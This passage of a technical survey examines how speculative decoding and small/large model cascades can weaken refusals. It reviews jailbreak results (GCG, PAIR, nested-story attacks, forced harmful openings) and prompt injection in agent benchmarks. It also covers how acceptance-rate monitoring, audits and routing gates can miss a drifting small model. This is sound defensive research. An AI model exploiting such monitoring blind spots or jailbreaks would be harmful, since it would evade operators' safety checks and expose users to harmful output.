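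The clearest measurements of general drift come from low-resource languages, which have little training text. Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, compared small and large models in nine such languages and four well-resourced ones, using Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. Total variation distance tended to be higher and acceptance rates lower in languages with less text. The pattern was stronger for translation than for stories. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) found a 13 percent gap in acceptance rates between the fastest and slowest languages with a pair of Qwen2.5 models.

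Both studies measured these differences in a cascade, but neither tested safety. Under exact verification, speakers of these languages get slower replies, but the replies still follow the large model's distribution. If an operator loosened the check until every language ran equally fast, replies would drift furthest from that distribution in the languages where the two models differ most.

Training the small model to imitate the large one may not remove the problem. Paudel and colleagues found that this training helped on similar prompts but carried over poorly to other tasks in the same language. A small model trained to imitate the large one's translations could therefore still differ from it in what it refuses.

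### Long reasoning and tool use

In long reasoning, some harm becomes apparent only after the model combines several pieces of information. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered harmful objectives across long texts. Two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model responded safely every time they only had to retrieve an explicit request, but 18 percent of one version's responses and 45 percent of the other's were unsafe when they had to infer the objective. The study didn't compare model sizes or test a cascade.

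*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) found that intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps usually kept the rest of the output safe. This is a reason to have the large model write those steps, but doing so may not help when the harmful objective emerges later. Wang and colleagues found that relaxed verification can also lengthen replies, and a longer reply has more opportunities for a bad step. In Xu and colleagues' step-level tests, attack success rose with some pairs of models and fell with another.

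Tool use adds actions that later text can't undo. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is 39 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested a cascade on AgentDojo, where a model must finish a user's task despite prompt injections. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 26.4 percent of tasks and the 0.6-billion-parameter one on 7.8 percent. With relaxed verification, the cascade averaged about 20.7 percent, and the worst method scored about 10.9 percent. A model that ignores the attack but fails the task gets no credit, so part of the loss may reflect reduced ability rather than weaker security.

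Anthropic's comparison isolates the attacks better, but it tests each model separately. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1 percent of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 percent against Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5's rate was 24.4 percent when it operated a computer through its screen. The overall rate for Haiku 5.5's predecessor was 83.2 percent, so the gap between the small and large models has also narrowed here, though less completely than the gap in refusals.

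### Ranking the risks

Whether a gate can detect a gap between the models depends partly on when it compares them. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) measured how often a large model's drafting system accepted tokens from a small model with deeper safety training. The acceptance rate differed clearly between harmful prompts and school mathematics, mainly at the start of the reply. The models agreed more later because both were continuing the same text. Some of the difference may reflect the subject rather than the harm, but the result suggests that a gate should compare the models early in the reply.

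The ranking below is a judgement based mainly on the size of the gap between small and large models, and then on how hard that gap is for a gate to detect. Weak evidence also lowers a class's rank, but this doesn't mean the risk is small.

| Output | Gap between models | Visibility to the gate | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 70 to 81 points in small open models; a few points in recent Claude models | Low from the small model's confidence; better if the gate compares both models early | Strongest: measured in cascades and model by model |
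| Multi-step tool use | Large in small open models; 7.1 against 1.0 percent attack success in recent Claude models | Low, because a harmful action can look like a normal step | Moderate: measured in a cascade, but the score mixes ability and security |
| Long reasoning | Unclear | Low for quality scores, which can approve harmful steps | Moderate: cascade results differ in direction |
| Low-resource languages | Higher general drift; safety gap unknown | High if the gate compares both models | Moderate for drift, none for safety |
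| Confident false statements | Moderate and inconsistent | Partial, but low when the small model is sure | Limited: mostly model by model |
| Over-refusal | Apparently small, in either direction | Low from confidence; better if the gate compares both models early | Limited: small cascade tests |
| Biased answers | Unknown | Probably low when both answers are plausible | Weakest: one test, under exact verification |

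## When the small model is the safer one

A small model is sometimes more cautious than the large one it drafts for. This was true of Kadadekar's Llama pair, where exact verification removed the small model's extra caution. Developers can also deliberately train the small model to be more cautious, because retraining a model with 1 billion parameters costs far less than retraining one with 13 or 70 billion. They then have to change the verification step so that the small model's caution carries through to the output.

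Suppose the two models in the running example swap refusal rates, so the small model refuses with probability 0.90 and the large one with 0.30. Under exact verification, the system refuses 30 percent of the time. Adding Zhang and colleagues' exact check on the first few tokens to a relaxed system would also remove the safer small model's influence on those tokens.

### Mixing the two distributions

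Wang, Zhu and Cheng designed Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) for large models with shallow safety training. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to recover from harmful openings, and left the large model unchanged. The two models must share a vocabulary. At each position, SSD gives every candidate token the score

p(x) + α · (q(x) − p(x))

and rescales the scores into a distribution. With α = 0 this is the large model's distribution, and with α = 1 it is the small one's. A single fixed α worked badly with Llama 2 13B: high values damaged its answers to school mathematics problems, and low values left it open to attack.

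SSD therefore switches between two schemes according to the match ratio. This is the share of each block of seven tokens that the small model drafted and the mixed distribution accepted. High agreement selects the Intersection scheme and low agreement selects Union. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two the wrong way round.)

| | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep ordinary answers useful | Let refusals through |
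| Candidate tokens | At least ten that rank high in both models | The top ten from each model |
| α for Llama 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| α for Vicuna | 0.45 | 2 |
| Refusal probability in the swapped example, with the Llama 2 settings | 0.48 | 0.78 |

If none of the large model's few most probable tokens is in the intersection, SSD uses the large model's own top ten, so that the small model's limited ability does not make a good answer worse. Union is needed because a refusal with very low probability under the large model might never enter the intersection. For Vicuna, an older chat model with weak safety training, the Union score is 2q(x) − p(x), which also penalises tokens that the large model favours.

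SSD starts every reply under Intersection and writes seven tokens before it can switch. In the experiments it always took the highest-scoring token, so the swapped example would open with "comply", by 0.52 to 0.48. Low agreement would then trigger Union, and the small model would have to change a reply that had begun to comply into a refusal. It therefore needs training in recovery as well as refusal.

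The threshold for switching starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 after each block without a switch, because the models agree more as the shared text grows. It reaches zero after six such blocks, or 42 tokens. From then on, SSD can switch to Union only after a block with no matching tokens, so it offers little protection against harm that first appears late in a reply.

### Results with SSD

The main test forced each reply to begin with part of a harmful answer. The table shows attack success after 20 forced tokens, along with scores on school mathematics. "Retrained" means the large model itself received the recovery training. TinyLlama was the small model in the first three rows and Llama 3.2 1B in the last.

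| Large model | Attack success (%): alone | Retrained | SSD | Mathematics score (%): alone | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 15.9 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4 | – | 5.5 | 32.3 | – | 26.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 81.8 | 10.3 | 75.2 |

SSD gave most of the protection that retraining did, and more for Vicuna, while lowering mathematics scores less. But the comparison probably makes SSD look better than it should. Retraining cut Llama 3.1's mathematics score by 71 points, whereas Qi and colleagues' recovery training barely changed most of their model's benchmark scores, so the retrained Llama may have been a poor example of retraining.

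Wang, Zhu and Cheng measured over-refusal only with Llama 2 7B. The share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 20.0 to 20.8 percent as measured by a language-model judge, and from 26.8 to 30.4 percent as measured by a search for refusal phrases. Retraining raised the same figures to 29.6 and 49.2 percent.

In a test with 50 prompts, SSD reduced the time per token by 8 percent for Vicuna, 11 percent for Llama 2 7B and 29 percent for Llama 2 13B. The test did not include ordinary speculative decoding, so how much speed SSD loses in exchange for safety is unknown.

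Giving the small model more weight doesn't always improve safety. When the researchers raised α under Intersection from 0.3 to 0.6, attack success after 20 forced tokens rose to 8.2 percent. They suggest that a mixture closer to the small model agrees with it more often, so SSD switches to Union less.

### Carrying a reward over from the small model

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, started with a large model that had no preference training. Such training usually maximises a reward r, which scores how good a reply is, while penalising departures from the starting model. Its ideal result for the large model is

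π*(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(βr(x))

where β sets the weight of the reward. Li and colleagues try to sample from π* without training the large model. They train only the small one, which changes its distribution from q₀ to q₁.

The standard acceptance test reproduces the large model's distribution, p, so it would cancel the effect of this training. It would also be slow, because it would accept fewer of the small model's tokens. With a 125-million-parameter draft model and a 6.7-billion-parameter large model, preference training lowered the acceptance rate from 0.33 to 0.08.

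The new rule drafts from q₁ but computes the acceptance probability with q₀:

min(1, p(x)/q₀(x))

After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, q₁(x) · (p(x)/q₀(x) − 1)).

If the small model's training was ideal, q₁(x)/q₀(x) equals e^(βr(x)), so p(x) · q₁(x)/q₀(x) gives the distribution of an ideally trained large model. The probability that the small model drafts x and the software accepts it is then min(q₁(x), π*(x)), and the replacements supply the rest of π*(x), as in the proof for exact verification.

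That proof leaves out the constants that make the probabilities sum to 1. The result is exact only if Σ p(x) · q₁(x)/q₀(x) equals 1, which the method doesn't ensure. Suppose training raises the small model's refusal probability from 0.30 to 0.90, and the untrained large model refuses with probability 0.10. This training multiplies the small model's probability of "refuse" by 3 and that of "comply" by 1/7. Applying the same factors to the large model and rescaling gives a refusal probability of 0.70. But the rule accepts a drafted "refuse" only one time in three and replaces every rejected one with "comply", so the system refuses with probability 0.30. In this example, the rule is exact only if the untrained large model also refuses with probability 0.30.

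A second gap arises because the reward applies to whole replies while the rule works token by token. The ratio q₁/q₀ at each token reflects how the small model would finish the reply, and the large model might finish it differently.

Li and colleagues scored replies with a separate reward model, using prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Large model | Reward: alone | Exact speculative sampling | Shifted sampling | Seconds per reply: alone | Shifted sampling |
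|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63 | 5.74 | 6.14 | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.21 | 2.00 | 3.88 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| OPT 13B | 3.13 | 3.85 | 4.06 | 9.5 | 13.6 |

Shifted sampling raised the reward by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but each figure comes from a single run. Exact speculative sampling should have matched the large model alone, yet it scored 1.2 points lower in one case and 0.7 higher in another. Noise or a fault in the code could explain much of the gain. Shifted sampling was also slower than the large model alone in all three cases. The reported speed-ups of 2.9 to 5.4 times are measured against generating several replies and keeping the best.

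It is also doubtful that the small models met the theorem's main condition. In two of the three pairs, the preference-trained small model's own reward was lower than q₀'s. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily verify the condition because the true reward is unknown. The best results for the 13-billion-parameter pair came from a modified replacement rule that the theorem doesn't cover.

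*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to flow models, which turn random noise into data. It takes the reward from a small model before and after training and uses it to steer a large model that stays unchanged.

### Why reward selection needs a correction

Other systems use an explicit reward model to choose among the small model's drafts. In soft best-of-n sampling, the software draws n candidate steps from q and picks one with probability proportional to e^(βr(y)). As n grows, the output approaches

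q(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Σ q(z) · e^(βr(z))

which is the small model's distribution tilted towards high rewards. The large model's probabilities appear nowhere in it, so the small model's habits survive unless the reward model penalises them.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, derive a correction. They want the tilted large model, p(y) · e^(βr(y)), but the drafts come from q. Each draft therefore needs a weight w(y) for which q(y) · w(y) = p(y) · e^(βr(y)). Dividing by q(y) gives

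w(y) = (p(y)/q(y)) · e^(βr(y)) = e^(β·r̃(y)), where r̃(y) = r(y) + (1/β) · log(p(y)/q(y))

The added term lowers the score of any step that is more probable under the small model than under the large one. Computing p(y) takes one pass of the large model.

Suppose the reward model scores refusing and complying equally. In the original running example, the small model refuses 30 percent of the time and the large model 90 percent. Selection without the correction refuses at the small model's rate, and the correction, given enough candidates, raises this to the large model's rate. If the two models' refusal rates are swapped, the correction lowers the refusal rate from 90 to 30 percent. It removes a safer small model's influence, as exact verification does, so any added safety has to come from the reward.

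Li and colleagues' acceptance ratio is a special case of this formula. If the reward is (1/β) · log(q₁/q₀) and the drafts come from q₁, the weight is (p/q₁) · (q₁/q₀) = p/q₀. The small model's training still affects the output because it now counts as the reward.

Geuter and colleagues' full method adds a threshold. If the selected draft's corrected score is below 0.5, the large model writes n candidate steps and the software chooses among those by ordinary reward. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and 16 candidates per step, average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks was:

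| Method | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n from the small model | 58.5 | 1.01 |
| RSD, which uses the uncorrected reward | 60.9 | 0.96 |
| Guided Speculative Inference | 66.9 | 1.21 |
| Best-of-n from the large model | 69.4 | 1.82 |

RSD kept 98 percent of drafted steps, which explains why it did little better than the small model. In one problem, the small model rounded 233/43 to 5.5. The reward model scored this step 0.998 out of 1, but the corrected score was 0.148, so the large model rewrote it as 5.4186. The correction also rejects some correct steps that the large model would have worded differently.

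The theory gives little assurance at the settings used in the experiments. Geuter and colleagues prove that the output approaches the tilted large model as n, the number of candidates, grows, but only for the version without the threshold. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the n their bound requires grows with e^(2β). In their example with β = 1, about 200 candidates are enough. The experiments used β = 20 and at most 256 candidates, but the same calculation requires about 7 × 10¹⁸ at that β. They caution that the bound may not be tight and advise against using it to choose settings.

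With a β of 20, a small difference in reward can also greatly change the refusal probability. If the reward model scores compliance only 0.11 higher than refusal, the tilted large model's refusal probability in the original example falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

The software also can't select a safe step unless the small model drafts one. If the small model is fine-tuned to comply 95 percent of the time, all four drafts comply in 81 percent of cases. Calculated from first-token probabilities, the correction then lowers the score by 0.11, so a harmful draft with a reward of 0.9 still clears the threshold. The correction can be much larger over a whole step, as in the rounding example.

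### Safety on unfamiliar inputs

SSD adds safety only where the small model remains safe. If a jailbreak works on both models, they agree, and nothing triggers SSD's switch to Union. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that jailbreak prompts can transfer across diverse models.

If the attack works only on the small model, the disagreement between the models triggers Union, which gives the small model a weight of 0.8. In the original running example, that would raise the probability of "comply" from 0.10 to 0.58. The first seven tokens reduce this danger because they are generated under Intersection, where the large model's refusal is still more likely than compliance, at 0.72 to 0.28.

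Wang, Zhu and Cheng partly tested how well SSD resists unfamiliar attacks by trying three that do not resemble the small model's recovery training. GCG adds an optimised string of characters, PAIR uses another model to keep rewording the request, and DeepInception uses nested stories. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B alone | Llama 2 7B with SSD | Vicuna alone | Vicuna with SSD | Vicuna retrained |
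|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 6 | 86 | 10 | 0 |
| PAIR | 4 | 4 | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| DeepInception | 4 | 0 | 58 | 8 | 0 |

Llama 2 already resisted most of these attacks, so Vicuna is the better test. SSD blocked most of the attacks on Vicuna, but retraining worked better, whereas SSD had done better against forced openings. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suggest this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. They do not report how the small model performed alone, or any attack optimised against both models together, which a determined attacker would try.

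For the other two methods, nobody has tested safety on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same preference dataset, and warn that a draft model aligned for one task may not do well on others. If the training did not change the draft model's responses to some type of prompt, q₁ would equal q₀, their rule would become exact verification, and the user would get the unaligned large model's output. Geuter and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics and science. Its safety would depend mainly on whether the reward model gave low scores to unfamiliar kinds of harmful output.

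The closest thing to an outside test is of a similar method, SecDecoding, which also uses a small model, with 1 billion parameters, to steer a large one. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to 1.5 times. Xu and colleagues compared SecDecoding with SafeSpec, whose safety head doesn't depend on a safer small model.

With Qwen3-32B, SecDecoding cut the average attack success rate from 0.65 to 0.22 but raised over-refusal from 0.01 to 0.42. The success rate was at most 0.15 for five of the seven attacks, but 0.57 for nested stories and 0.62 for planted reasoning. SecDecoding did not protect the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the attack success rate was 0.53 with it and 0.51 with no defence. It also ran at about 0.6 times the speed of the undefended models, perhaps because Xu and colleagues tested it without speculative decoding.

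On the same DeepSeek model, an older method, SafeDecoding, cut attack success to 0.09. It takes its safety signal from a fine-tuned copy of the large model, so the small helper may have been the weak point, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

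## Detecting changes in the small model after deployment

Operators usually test a cascade before launch, with one version of each model and one set of prompts. Later, someone may fine-tune, compress or retrain the small model, the operator may update only the large model, or users may start sending different prompts.

### How the two models come apart

*When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers update large models for quality, safety, cost or new hardware, and refresh the small ones much less often. If developers retrain a large model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak, a system with exact verification has the fix at once, but in a system with a confidence gate, the small model never receives the fix and can still answer the jailbreak whenever the gate keeps its reply.

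*FlexSpec* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) kept the small model, Llama-2-7B, fixed and measured the acceptance rate with three versions of a 70-billion-parameter large model. The rate was 0.72 with the base version, 0.45 with a version tuned for mathematics and 0.18 with one tuned for programming. The paper tested each version in its own subject, so the change of prompts may explain some of the fall. But other pairs of models tend to agree fairly well on code, so the tuning probably explains most of the fall to 0.18.

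New prompts can make the two models' outputs diverge even if neither model changes. In *TIDE*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2026) used a draft model trained on English for requests in Korean, Arabic, Chinese and French. The system ran at 0.70 to 0.86 times the speed of the large model alone. Wang, Bie and colleagues warn that a draft model can become stale within hours.

### Retraining on live traffic

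Several recent systems respond by retraining the draft model while it is in use. *When Drafts Evolve* (2026) describes the general loop, in which the draft model proposes tokens, the large model checks them, and the draft model learns from the feedback. *OmniDraft* (2025) does this at regular intervals on the user's device. Together AI offers a commercial system that learns from live traffic, because even a customised draft model can fall behind as workloads change. Amazon's SageMaker service trains draft models on curated data or the customer's own data, which can include traffic captured from a running system, according to AWS's *ModelSpeculativeDecodingConfig* page.

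This training rewards acceptance, so it moves q towards p on the prompts that users currently send, which should usually reduce drift. But it could increase drift on prompts that are rare in the traffic. Park and colleagues' system deploys a retrained draft model if its acceptance rate on recent data beats the previous average. Suppose retraining raises acceptance by two points on half of all tokens and lowers it by 50 points on the 0.5 percent that come from harmful requests. The average rises by 0.75 points, so the system deploys the new model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that training on recent traffic may erode what the model learned earlier, and that they did not test how this erosion builds up.

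*SpecBlock* (2026) penalises the draft model for moving far from its original distribution, and restores an earlier version if the accepted length falls for three consecutive intervals. These safeguards could limit a harmful change, but they don't test for one.

With exact verification, changes to the small model cannot affect refusals. Wang, Bie and colleagues deployed a draft model with random weights. In a test where the subject of the requests changed abruptly, it needed about 10,000 requests to reach an average accepted length of 2.46 tokens, close to the 2.57 of a model trained in advance. Until then, generation was slower. If the same retraining loop were used with a relaxed check, every update would change the system's output.

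### What the acceptance rate reveals

Exact verification accepts a drafted token with probability 1 − TV(p, q), so the acceptance rate measures disagreement between the two models without extra computation. The serving software already counts drafted and accepted tokens. Kadadekar obtained a rate for each request by reading vLLM's totals before and after it. *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives an example of the signal working, in which a system using the EAGLE-3 drafting method maintained its task performance on KoMT-Bench, a Korean test, while its accepted length fell.

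The raw counts need some care, because a rejection also discards every token drafted after it. If each token passes with probability a, a round of k drafted tokens yields on average

a + a² + … + aᵏ

accepted tokens. With a = 0.80 and k = 6, that is 2.95 tokens out of 6, so the counters show 49 percent when the models agree 80 percent of the time. Dividing accepted tokens by accepted tokens plus rejections gives the correct 80 percent.

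The rule for when to stop drafting also affects how many of the drafted tokens the large model accepts. *TapOut* (Sridhar, Sinnadurai and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a program that makes this decision. On coding prompts, with the same two Llama models, the large model accepted 48 percent of drafted tokens under one version and 83 percent under the other. An operator who changes this rule therefore needs a new baseline.

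At temperature 0, the acceptance rate depends only on whether the two models have the same top token. In the running example, the small model's top token is "comply" and the large model's is not, so the rate is zero whether the small model gives "comply" a probability of 0.70 or 0.95. At temperature 1, raising that probability from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers the rate from 0.40 to 0.15.

The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the small model complies more or less often than the large model. If the large model complies 10 percent of the time, the acceptance rate is 0.90 whether the small model never complies or complies 20 percent of the time. Retraining could shift the small model between these two behaviours without changing the rate.

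The rate at which the large model accepts drafts can fall even when neither model has changed. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) studies attackers who write prompts that make the large model reject drafts. A fixed set of reference prompts helps identify the cause of a fall. If acceptance falls on live traffic but not on the reference set, the live prompts have probably changed. If it falls on both, comparing each model's probabilities on the reference set with previously stored values shows which model changed.

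Checking reply length also takes little extra work, and exact verification should preserve the large model's distribution of lengths. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on a model for operations research, found that sampled replies to open-ended prompts were 4 to 11 times as long with drafting as without it. The report attributes this to diverging text and sensitivity to the stopping conditions. A gap that large suggests the system was not reproducing the large model's distribution, whatever its acceptance rate.

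### What other gates reveal

Relaxed verification weakens the signal because it accepts many of the tokens on which the models disagree. Sharma proves that several relaxed rules for greedy decoding allow a larger divergence between p and q before they can reject a draft. The table applies some of the rules from earlier sections to a small model that starts out identical to the large one and whose compliance rate then rises from 10 to 70 percent.

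| Rule | Openings accepted before (%) | Openings accepted after (%) | System complies after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Lenient ratio test, α = 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Equal mixture of p and q | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Typical acceptance, ε = 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Divergence threshold, 0.3 bits | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Confidence gate, threshold 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

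In these cases, the signal weakens as the damage gets worse. With any of the relaxed rules, however, the operator can recover the full signal with little extra computation. The software already has p and q at each drafted position, so it can log the exact test's acceptance probability, min(1, p(x)/q(x)), even though it uses a different rule to accept or reject the token. *OmniDraft* already computes this probability to train a component that predicts acceptance.

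When a confidence gate keeps the small model's output, the large model never runs on it, so there are no large-model scores to monitor for changes. Scoring the small model's drafts on deferred requests wouldn't fill this gap, because the small model was unsure on those requests and its drafts there reveal little about the ones it answered confidently. Confidence is a weak guide to agreement even on ordinary prompts. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026), the correlation between entropy and acceptance was −0.15 to −0.20 in four kinds of task.

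The only information available from a router is how many requests it sends to each model. Step-level systems in which the large model scores each draft can provide more information. The large model already reads every step, so the software could record the probabilities the large model assigns to the drafted words alongside the quality score.

### Why averages hide a change

Suppose the acceptance rate falls from 0.80 to 0.30 on sensitive prompts, which account for 0.5 percent of tokens. The overall rate becomes

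0.995 × 0.80 + 0.005 × 0.30 = 0.7975

A fall of a quarter of a percentage point in the average acceptance rate is easily mistaken for ordinary variation. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, acceptance rates ranged from 26.3 percent on summarisation to 54.1 percent on coding. At these rates, moving one percent of tokens from coding to summarisation would lower the average by 0.28 points, slightly more than the collapse on sensitive prompts did.

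Operators need a separate acceptance baseline for each category of prompt. They can't borrow baselines from another system, since acceptance was highest for coding in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* but highest for chat in Abdellatif's tests. Each language also needs its own baseline, because Paudel and colleagues found lower acceptance in languages with less training text. Acceptance may also be low for attacks even when nothing has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that exact verification ran code and mathematics 1.65 to 1.85 times as fast as the large model alone, but jailbreak prompts only 1.05 to 1.33 times as fast, so the two models probably disagree more on jailbreaks.

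Even within a category, an average acceptance rate can hide a change in the first few tokens. If the acceptance rate for the first token falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and nothing else changes, the average over a 200-token reply falls by only 0.002. Logging acceptance separately for the first few tokens of sensitive replies would show the change clearly.

An alarm can also miss a gradual change if its baseline moves with the data. Park and colleagues' system keeps a short-term and a long-term moving average of acceptance, and resumes collecting training data when the short-term average falls below the long-term one by a set margin. If acceptance declines slowly enough, both averages fall together and the gap never reaches that margin. A fixed baseline from the launch tests would catch this. Park and colleagues also note that their system takes time to adapt after an abrupt shift, though it can switch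 drafting off in the meantime.

### Auditing the replies that a gate kept

Where the large model doesn't normally run, the operator has to run it on purpose. The cheaper method is to give it a random sample of prompts together with the small model's replies. One pass per reply produces p for every token the small model wrote. For tokens sampled from q, the average of

1 − min(1, p(x)/q(x))

is an unbiased estimate of TV(p, q), because it is the rate at which exact verification would have rejected them. In the running example, a kept "comply" contributes 1 − 0.10/0.70 = 0.857 and a kept "refuse" contributes 0. Since the small model complies 70 percent of the time, the average is 0.60, the true distance.

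This audit adds little work for the large model. If the small model answers 80 percent of requests itself and the operator audits one in a hundred of those, the large model's share of traffic rises from 20 to 20.8 percent. The operator must choose the audited requests at random, because choosing the replies with the lowest confidence would miss a small model that had started giving harmful replies with high confidence.

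The audit should report the first few tokens separately, because averaging over whole replies would understate the problem. A large model with shallow safety training may assign fairly high probability to the rest of a harmful answer once the opening is in its context. For a smaller sample, the large model can also generate its own reply to the same prompt, and one judge can grade both replies. The difference in the rate of harmful answers, multiplied by the share of requests kept, estimates the excess error from Sun and colleagues' formula.

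A random sample contains few sensitive prompts. Suppose they make up 0.5 percent of kept requests and the small model wrongly answers a fifth of them. A random audit of 2,000 replies would include about ten sensitive prompts and two harmful answers, with a 14 percent chance of including no harmful answers. An audit of 1,000 sensitive prompts would include about 200 harmful answers. The operator can then estimate the overall rate by weighting each category's rate by its share of traffic. The operator still needs to randomly sample some of the remaining traffic, because the classifier that labels prompts as sensitive will miss some attacks.

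### Testing after each change

An audit can find only problems that have already reached users. Before any change goes live, the operator can run the old system, the new system and the large model alone on the same safety prompts. Kadadekar's screen is a template for this comparison. Kadadekar also used McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts where the verdict changed and compares how many changed in each direction. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the chance of six changes all going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent. Six changes from refusal to compliance, with none the other way, are therefore significant at the usual 5 percent level, whether the set contains 200 prompts or 2,000.

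The tests should use the same temperature that users get. Suppose a small model behind a confidence gate goes from complying 10 percent of the time to 40 percent. It still always refuses at temperature zero, so a test there would miss the change. At higher temperatures, verdicts also vary by chance, so the operator needs to average over several replies per prompt.

It also helps to test the monitoring. An operator could install a deliberately harmful draft model, similar to Kadadekar's, in a private copy of the system and check that the acceptance logs and audits detect it.

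### How many prompts are enough

Finding no failures doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, which is the highest rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence. The bound rises with each failure found:

| Failures found | Upper bound on the rate | With 300 prompts (%) | With 3,000 prompts (%) |
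|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6 | 0.26 |

These bounds apply to each category separately, so an operator who wants a limit of 0.1 percent in ten categories needs 30,000 prompts. Repeating a prompt doesn't add an independent trial. If the judge detects only half the harmful answers, the bound for a clean result doubles to 6/n.

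A strict test can also reject a good system. Suppose the operator wants to show that harmful answers occur less than once in 500 replies, which takes 1,500 replies with no failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 replies meets the requirement but has only a 22 percent chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few failures would be less likely to reject it.

Continuous retraining makes such tests impractical. Wang, Bie and colleagues got the best overall speed by sending a new draft model to the server every 80 requests. At that rate, many newer versions would replace the one being tested before a 3,000-prompt test finished. Releasing untested versions is acceptable with exact verification, but with a relaxed check or a confidence gate, the operator would have to update far less often and test each version before release.

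### A routing gate with a statistical guarantee

Uddin and Bauer, in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (ACL 2026 Student Research Workshop), build the sample-size calculation into the gate. Their router reads only the prompt. They call a query unsafe for the small model if the small model would answer it wrongly and the large one correctly, so "safety" here means correctness, not harm.

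A logistic regression classifier scores each prompt by how likely it is to be safe in this sense. The software then chooses a threshold using a calibration set, for which both models' results are known. For each candidate threshold, it counts the prompts that the small model would keep and the violations among them, and calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper confidence limit on the violation rate. For zero violations at 95 percent confidence, this limit is the 3/n rule. The gate uses the lowest threshold whose limit is at most α, the violation rate that the operator will tolerate.

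The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the violation rate among kept queries will not exceed α. It holds even if the classifier is poor, since a poor classifier simply keeps fewer queries. Uddin and Bauer tested it with δ = 0.10, with Mixtral 8x7B as the small model and GPT-4 as the large one:

| Test and method | Tolerated violations, α (%) | Actual violations (%) | Kept by the small model (%) | Cost saved (%) |
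|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, conformal gate | 30 | 28.0 | 36.7 | 35 |
| School mathematics, ordinary tuning | 30 | 31.7 | 59.6 | 58 |
| General knowledge, conformal gate | 20 | 19.1 | 90.3 | 87 |
| General knowledge, ordinary tuning | 20 | 19.6 | 92.6 | 90 |

Uddin and Bauer treat the mathematics result as the main finding because ordinary tuning exceeded the limit. But the excess was 1.7 points in a single split of the data with roughly 670 kept queries, which is about one standard error. The proof also has a gap, because the confidence limit is valid for a threshold chosen in advance, whereas the search tries many thresholds on the same data. They rely on violations falling steadily as the threshold rises, which they confirmed at more than 99 percent of steps, and they point to a stricter search that doesn't need this assumption.

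An operator could relabel the data so that a violation means complying with a request that the large model would refuse. The tolerances would then need to be far below 20 or 30 percent. Even α = 0.01 could be meaningless on mixed traffic, because if harmful requests were 0.5 percent of kept queries, the small model could comply with all of them and the gate would still meet its target. Uddin and Bauer state that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, so harmful requests would need their own calibration set.

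That would be demanding. Uddin and Bauer derive how selective a gate must be: it has to keep safe queries at least

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

times as often as unsafe ones, where π is the share of queries that are safe for the small model. For school mathematics, C was 1.28. In the running example, the small model complies where the large one would refuse 0.70 × 0.90 = 63 percent of the time, if the two choose independently, so π is 0.37. With α = 0.01, C is about 169. A gate that reads only the prompt is unlikely to be that selective, so it would probably have to send almost all such requests to the large model.

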